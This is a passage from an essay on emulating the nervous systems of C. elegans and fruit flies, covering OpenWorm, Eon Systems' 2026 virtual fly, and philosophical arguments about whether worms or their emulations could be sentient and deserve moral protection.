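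David Dalrymple had made this point in 2011, in a discussion below Kaufman's post *Whole Brain Emulation*, by comparing a connectome to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols removed and only the wires left. An engineer with such a diagram could see that two points were connected, but not whether a resistor, a battery or a transistor lay between them. If the engineer failed to build a working radio from it, that would be no reason to doubt that radios work because of their circuits.

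Dalrymple's remedy was to disturb individual neurons in living worms thousands of times, record how the rest of the network responded, and use a statistical model to choose what to try next. The later light-activation experiments used a similar approach on a smaller scale. The mismatch between their results and the anatomy is what one would expect if Dalrymple's comparison was right.

But Dalrymple badly underestimated how long this would take. He put the chance of a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system at 76 per cent by June 2014 and 99.8 per cent by the start of 2020. He attributed most of the remaining 0.2 per cent to the possibility that the problem was hard enough to take eight years. No such simulation existed by either date. According to *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021), Dalrymple left the project in 2012 and later said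 that a million dollars at the start would have kept it going.

The failed forecasts are evidence against Dalrymple's timetable, but not against functionalism. Functionalists can blame missing data for now, but that explanation would fail if researchers measured the strengths and signs of the connections and the chemical signals throughout a worm's nervous system, and a model built from those measurements still behaved nothing like a worm. Researchers would then first suspect the equations for the neurons, but repeated failures with better equations would begin to count against the idea that a computer can reproduce what a nervous system does.

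The Cogburns also point out that a worm's behaviour depends on its body, its surroundings and its chemical state. So a good model must include more than neurons, as OpenWorm's does, but that doesn't make such a model impossible. Their stronger argument is that if a worm is this hard to model, a human brain with 86 billion neurons will be far harder.

In 2011, Kaufman estimated that uploading a human would take 350 years. The worm's connectome had been published 25 years earlier, and Kaufman allowed ten more years for a working worm. Kaufman then assumed that a human would take 100 times as much discovery, and that success with the worm would attract enough people to speed up the work tenfold, which gave 35 × 100 ÷ 10. The factors of 100 and 10 were guesses, and Kaufman acknowledged very wide error bars. Another commenter objected that most of the work in sequencing the human genome had gone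 into developing the methods, after which progress was rapid. The same could happen with uploading, but the ten years Kaufman allowed for the worm ran out in 2021.

Some researchers are now trying to collect the missing data. Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, wants to supplement the worm's wiring diagram with the chemical signature of each connection and images of the whole animal's activity as it behaves.

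### The fruit fly of 2026

The claim to have uploaded an animal returned in March 2026 with Eon Systems' virtual fly, which prompted the digital sphinx paper. Andregg (2026) called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, claimed 91 per cent behaviour accuracy but did not explain how anyone had measured it. Andregg wrote that the fly needed only four things: the graph of connections, their weights estimated from synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple rule for when a neuron fires.

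Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and exchanges signals with the virtual body every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but the model uses only a few of them, such as two for steering and one for walking forward. These act on separate controllers that move the legs and were trained to imitate real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affected the body. The model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and the simulated vision has little effect on what the fly does.

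Eon therefore has a partial model of a fly's brain running in a body that could already walk. Whether the model matches a particular fly is a more interesting question than it was for OpenWorm, because the brain's wiring comes from a single animal. But the model gives every neuron the same properties and multiplies all the synapse counts by the same constant, so it leaves out much of what might distinguish that fly from others. Eon also reported no comparison with that fly's behaviour or memories. Without one, nobody can say that the model resembles that fly more than any other, let alone that the fly survived in the model.

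Supporters of uploading were among the critics. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, asked whether Eon's fly carried the memories or synaptic weights of an individual. If not, the foundation wrote in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, it was "a generic model, not an upload". The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the same body in this way might have produced a walking fly. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, said it might be better to call the result a digital twin or an embodied model. "Embodied model" seems better, since "twin" normally implies a particular individual.

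In September, Google and the Janelia research campus released a map of more than 166,000 neurons from one male fly. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked. Within days, hobbyists had connected models based on the map to video games. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) describes a version of Doom in which each frame stimulates the model's sensory neurons and damage to the player stimulates two dopamine cells, in the hope that the model will learn to survive. In a Super Mario 64 project, Mario kept flying into a wall. Downes (2026) reports in *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn’t Learn* that another hobbyist's model played Pong but did not learn.

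Patrick Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, responded to the excitement in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) by writing that "we have not uploaded flies". He found that most of the demonstrations whose code was available did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the one that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, said that it had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of visual input. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program could have produced much of the behavior itself. The new map, like the worm's, also lacks the exact strengths and delays of the synapses.

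Kaufman's test would assess these claims more fairly than any video game, but running it on flies would take a lot of work. Mineault reports that people spent 33 person-years checking the first version of the map that Eon later used. At that rate, checking the scans of twenty trained flies would take 660 person-years. Better software should reduce this, but Eon's fly has about 460 times as many neurons as a worm, so the worm is still much easier to test.

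## Could an emulated worm have moral status?

In a 2024 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Jonathan Birch said that any being that can feel pleasure or pain deserves moral concern, and that there is no "VIP tier" for intelligent ones. If Birch is right, a worm's simplicity does not in itself rule out moral status. An emulated worm's moral status then depends on whether living worms are sentient and, if so, whether an emulation would be too.

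### Are living worms sentient?

In *The Conscious Nematode*, Becerra, Calixto and Orio (2023) looked for signs that worms have experiences of any kind, using hallmarks of consciousness from several competing theories. Having experiences is a lower bar than sentience, because an experience need not feel good or bad.

| Hallmark | Do worms have it? | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct overall states | Yes | During sleep, about 75 per cent of the neurons that are active in waking worms go quiet |
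| Combining information | Yes | Worms combine chemical, touch and temperature signals |
| Flexible evaluation | Perhaps | Salt normally attracts worms, but after 15 minutes of salt without food it briefly repels them |
| Body and self | Perhaps | A copy of the worm's movement commands helps it to separate its own motion from changes outside |
| Representing things in the world | Not known | Behaviour seems tied to the immediate surroundings |
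| Selective attention | Not known | None |

Becerra and colleagues reach no verdict. The two hallmarks of consciousness that worms clearly have are the weakest evidence, since a laptop also has a sleep mode and combines signals from a keyboard and a camera. The evidence on learning is more informative. One theory treats an animal as conscious if it can learn about complex patterns, build new associations on old ones, and connect a signal with something that happens after a delay. Worms have failed tests of the last ability, but the theory's supporters don't regard failure as proof that an animal isn't conscious.

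The review also mentions an attempt to measure the quantity that integrated information theory equates with consciousness. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, 302 neurons would have 2³⁰² possible states (about 8 × 10⁹⁰), which is too many to calculate with. The researchers simplified the worm's network to six nodes and got a positive score. This result is weak evidence about a real worm, and even supporters of the theory would not apply it to a worm simulated on an ordinary computer.

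The case against worm consciousness comes from a comparison with insects. In *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, Klein and Barron (2016) cite evidence that the basic capacity for experience in humans depends on the midbrain rather than the cortex. The midbrain combines information about an animal's surroundings and needs into a single model of the animal in space. Klein and Barron argue that insect brains do the same with different structures, and so probably support experience too.

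A worm's nervous system is also centralised, combines several senses and can learn. But according to Klein and Barron, worms have no spatial senses, so they cannot tell where they are or where anything else is. A hungry bee flies back to a place where it found food before, whereas a hungry worm moves around more, in no particular direction. Klein and Barron conclude that the worm's nervous system turns immediate sensations into immediate movements and probably doesn't support experience.

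Becerra and colleagues object that fruit fly larvae search much as worms do, although several theories count flies as conscious. Either the larvae are not yet conscious or this kind of search is a poor test of consciousness. The worm's copy of its own movement commands also weakens the contrast with insects, because Klein and Barron consider separating self-motion from outside changes one of the midbrain's main functions. Their updated account, *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025), says an animal's model of the world need not be a simple map, but still ties consciousness to spatial senses and the pursuit of goals.

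Klein and Barron make a good case that worms lack something insects have. It is much less certain that an animal needs this to feel anything, and they acknowledge that their theory of the midbrain could be wrong.

### Why Birch calls worms an investigation priority

Birch led a review for the British government that judged octopuses, crabs and their relatives against eight criteria for sentience. Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?* describes a paper that applied the same criteria to *C. elegans* and found substantial evidence of sentience there too. The paper's author proposed that researchers start by assuming that all animals are conscious. The philosopher Liz Irvine also thinks worms meet many of the criteria, but takes this as a reason to doubt the criteria.

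Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, disagrees with both and argues that worms meet only one of the criteria, the ability to detect harmful stimuli. Much of the dispute is about an experiment in which worms could reach an attractive smell only by crossing a surface that would dry them out. They crossed only if they were hungry enough. This looks like weighing a risk against a reward, which is another of the criteria.

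Birch replies that the worm probably doesn't weigh its hunger against the threat of dryness. Hunger seems only to make the worm less sensitive to dryness, through a single inhibitory connection. By contrast, a hermit crab takes the quality of its shell into account when deciding whether to leave it after an electric shock. The crab must somehow represent what it would lose, and Birch regards such representation as the real evidence of sentience.

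Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain*, acknowledge the critics' point that the worm's mechanism is plausibly too simple for conscious experience. This may be unfair to the worm, because biologists know its circuits unusually well, and a crab's decision might also look mechanical if they could trace it from cell to cell. Birch's argument avoids this problem only if it rests on what the circuit does rather than on the fact that it has been explained.

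Birch leaves open whether worms feel anything, because no theory of consciousness is good enough to show that a nervous system is too small for sentience. Birch also thinks it is never absurd to regard an animal as sentient. Birch therefore sorts animals by the state of the evidence. A system is a *sentience candidate* if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify welfare risks and design precautions. A system is an *investigation priority* if it falls short of this, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

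Birch classes adult insects, octopuses and crabs as sentience candidates. He classes nematodes as an investigation priority, along with spiders, snails and insect larvae. This seems a fair reading of the evidence. Even if worms can suffer, nobody yet knows enough to design sensible rules for their care.

### Would an emulation share the worm's sentience?

OpenWorm first made Birch take artificial sentience seriously, through a 2014 Smithsonian magazine article about the Lego robot. That was eight years before a Google engineer made headlines by claiming that a language model had feelings. Birch describes the robot as an early attempt at emulation, which is generous because Busbice had copied so little of how the cells work. But Birch was more interested in where the work might lead.

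Birch expected that if OpenWorm succeeded, researchers would move on to emulating flies, zebrafish and mice. Any of these emulations might be sentient without being especially intelligent. They would fail every test that relies on language, so people could easily dismiss them as toys. Birch worries that experimenters might then cause an "explosion of suffering" by running them without limit.

According to Birch, a complete emulation of *C. elegans* would not be a sentience candidate, because the worm itself is not one. A neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect or a mouse would be one if it behaved in the ways that made the living animal a candidate. Birch accepts that sentience might depend on physical details too small to affect behaviour, but thinks we should not risk assuming that it does.

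Birch told 80,000 Hours that reasonable people can disagree about whether an emulation of a sentient mind would also be sentient, because they can disagree about functionalism and about how finely an emulation would have to copy the brain. Birch thinks the living animal is more likely to be sentient than its emulation, but that the emulation could still be a candidate for sentience.

When the worm steers towards a smell, one part of a single neuron tracks the head's position as it swings from side to side, another part tracks the strength of the smell, and the neuron combines the two. A model that treats each neuron as a single point would leave this out, so Birch argues that a full emulation would have to include what happens inside the cells.

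A sign of pain is weak evidence that a model feels pain if the model was tuned to show it, just as crawling is weak evidence of accuracy in a model tuned to crawl. Birch calls this the gaming problem and recommends discounting any marker of sentience that a system or its designers may have gamed. It would be stronger evidence if OpenWorm's model protected an injured part of its body without being tuned to.

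### Treating virtual animals like real ones

Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014) proposes that, given this kind of uncertainty, we should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. An experimenter who would give a living mouse a painkiller should therefore do the equivalent for an emulated mouse. Sandberg reasons that treating an emulation that can't suffer too kindly is a smaller mistake than mistreating one that can.

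For a worm, this rule requires very little in practice. Britain's law on animal experiments covers only vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, so nobody needs a licence under it to cut, poison or starve a worm. If an emulated worm deserves the same treatment as a real one, a programmer may do these things to it too.

Birch makes a similar objection to a proposal by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who would give possibly conscious AI the same legal protection as other sentient beings. He argues that equal protection could mean no protection in a country that does not protect laboratory rats. Sandberg's rule covers ethics as well as law, so researchers who follow it might still have to treat both worms better than the law requires. But they cannot work out how much better until more is known about living worms.

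The analogy is also weaker where researchers can do things to emulations that they cannot do to animals. Killing a worm ends its life, but deleting an emulation may have no lasting effect if there is a backup. Researchers can also restore an emulation to its state before an experiment and repeat the experiment thousands of times.

### The argument from numbers

Because emulations are so easy to repeat, even a small chance that they are sentient might matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1 per cent chance that worms are sentient, and that if they are, there is a 10 per cent chance that an emulation inherits this. Ignoring the possibility that an emulation could be sentient when worms are not, the chance that the emulation is sentient is

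$$0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or one in a thousand. If researchers run it a million times, the expected number of sentient runs is 1,000.

The million runs all use the same kind of program, so presumably either all of them are sentient or none are. There is a 0.1 per cent chance that a million worms have had experiences, and a 99.9 per cent chance that none have. Somebody who cares only about the expected number will treat this the same as a thousand sentient worms for certain. Others may reasonably give less weight to such an unlikely outcome, or more weight because it would be so bad.

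The length of the runs matters too. A million runs as short as the 15-millisecond one in OpenWorm's roadmap would add up to about four hours of worm time, one thousandth of which is 15 seconds. If each run instead lasted for a worm's natural lifespan of about three weeks, the expected total would be more than 57 years. These figures don't measure how much of the time would be unpleasant.

One objection is that the probabilities are guesses. With a 10 per cent chance for the worm and 50 per cent for the emulation, the expected number of sentient runs rises to 50,000. With 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent, it falls to 10. There is no agreed way to choose between these figures. Someone could also use the argument to demand protection for almost any program by imagining enough runs. A trillion runs with a one-in-a-billion chance of sentience would again give an expected 1,000 sentient runs.

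*Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch 2025) proposes asking whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of "Is it sentient?", which avoids having to choose a probability. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Birch gave the example of somebody who insists that antibacterial soap causes bacteria unbearable pain on Tuesdays but is fine on Wednesdays. We can't prove that bacteria feel nothing, but this person has offered no evidence for treating the two days differently. Likewise, multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number of runs is not evidence that a precaution would help.

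Categories also have a drawback, since they ignore scale at the first step. An emulated worm falls below the bar for precautions whether researchers run it once or a billion times. The number of runs matters only once a system is a candidate and people are discussing which precautions would be proportionate. Categories are therefore a better guide to when regulation should begin, but rough numbers can still help compare different kinds of experiments.

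### Sparing live animals or multiplying suffering

One such comparison is between virtual worms and the living worms they might replace. Harvard Political Review asked two animal-protection groups, PETA and the Humane Society of the United States, about simulated animals. Both groups oppose most research on animals, partly because the animals suffer and partly because they differ too much from humans for the results to be useful. Virtual animals could reduce the suffering, but they would still differ too much from humans.

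Neither PETA nor the Humane Society had considered whether simulated animals need protection. PETA's Justin Goodman and the Humane Society's Kathleen Conlee were open to exploring the topic, but planned to focus on animals in real laboratories for the time being. Goodman said that PETA always gives animals the benefit of the doubt. According to the article, giving simulations the same benefit of the doubt might discourage virtual research and lead scientists to keep using live animals.

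Larson told Harvard Political Review that scientists could study thousands of virtual animals instead of dozens of real ones. Suppose that 5,000 virtual worms replace 50 living ones, and that the experiment would be equally unpleasant for any worm that could feel it. With the invented probabilities above, the expected number of sentient worms is 0.5 for the live experiment and 5 for the virtual one, so the replacement would increase the expected suffering tenfold.

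The chance that living worms are sentient does not change this ratio, because it applies equally to both sides. The ratio depends only on the chance that an emulation would be sentient if living worms are. If that chance is 10 per cent, virtual research is preferable only if it uses fewer than ten runs for each living worm it spares; at 1 per cent, it could use up to a hundred. People who disagree about whether worms are sentient could therefore still agree on whether to replace them with emulations.

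Virtual experiments need not be equally unpleasant, however. A programmer could switch off the neurons that detect harm whenever an experiment did not need them, without the side effects of a drug. Birch also points out that emulations would allow much more precise experiments than those that injure a living brain. Birch wanted to see more brain emulation and told 80,000 Hours that outlawing it would be a mistake, since it could replace research on clearly sentient animals.

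### What would precaution ask of OpenWorm today?

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial experience or knowingly risks doing so. Birch thinks the proposal deserves discussion, but that it may go further than necessary and that its scope is hard to define. For example, if the ban covered neuron-by-neuron emulations of sentience candidates, it would apply to a complete emulation of a fly but not to OpenWorm.

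Birch prefers licences tied to a code of good practice. Researchers would explain why the possible benefits justify the risks, and an independent panel would assess their reasons. Researchers would also disclose how many possible sentience candidates they were creating, and immediately publish evidence of any behaviour that counts as a marker of sentience in animals. Birch wants such rules to be developed ahead of the technology, because policy is slow to change and the technology may advance quickly.

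OpenWorm's present model gives little reason to require a licence. It copies an animal that is not a sentience candidate, and it leaves out most of what the animal's cells do. The project also works in the open, unlike most AI companies in Birch's view. It could still adopt parts of the code of practice with little effort, by recording how many runs it makes and how long they last, and by deciding in advance which behaviours would make it stop and ask for outside advice. This would be most useful before it begins automatic tuning, which could require very many runs.

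Studying living worms is more urgent, as their status as an investigation priority implies. Becerra and colleagues suggest repeating the failed learning tests with threats that worms face in nature, such as harmful bacteria, while recording the worms' neurons. They also suggest using c302, OpenWorm's framework for modelling the nervous system, to estimate integrated information. The learning tests seem more promising because they could change the minds of people who don't already accept integrated information theory.

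If worms did well on the tests, OpenWorm would be trying to emulate a sentience candidate, and Birch's case for independent review would apply to it directly. That case already applies to anyone trying to emulate a whole fly, as some of the 2026 projects hope to do.
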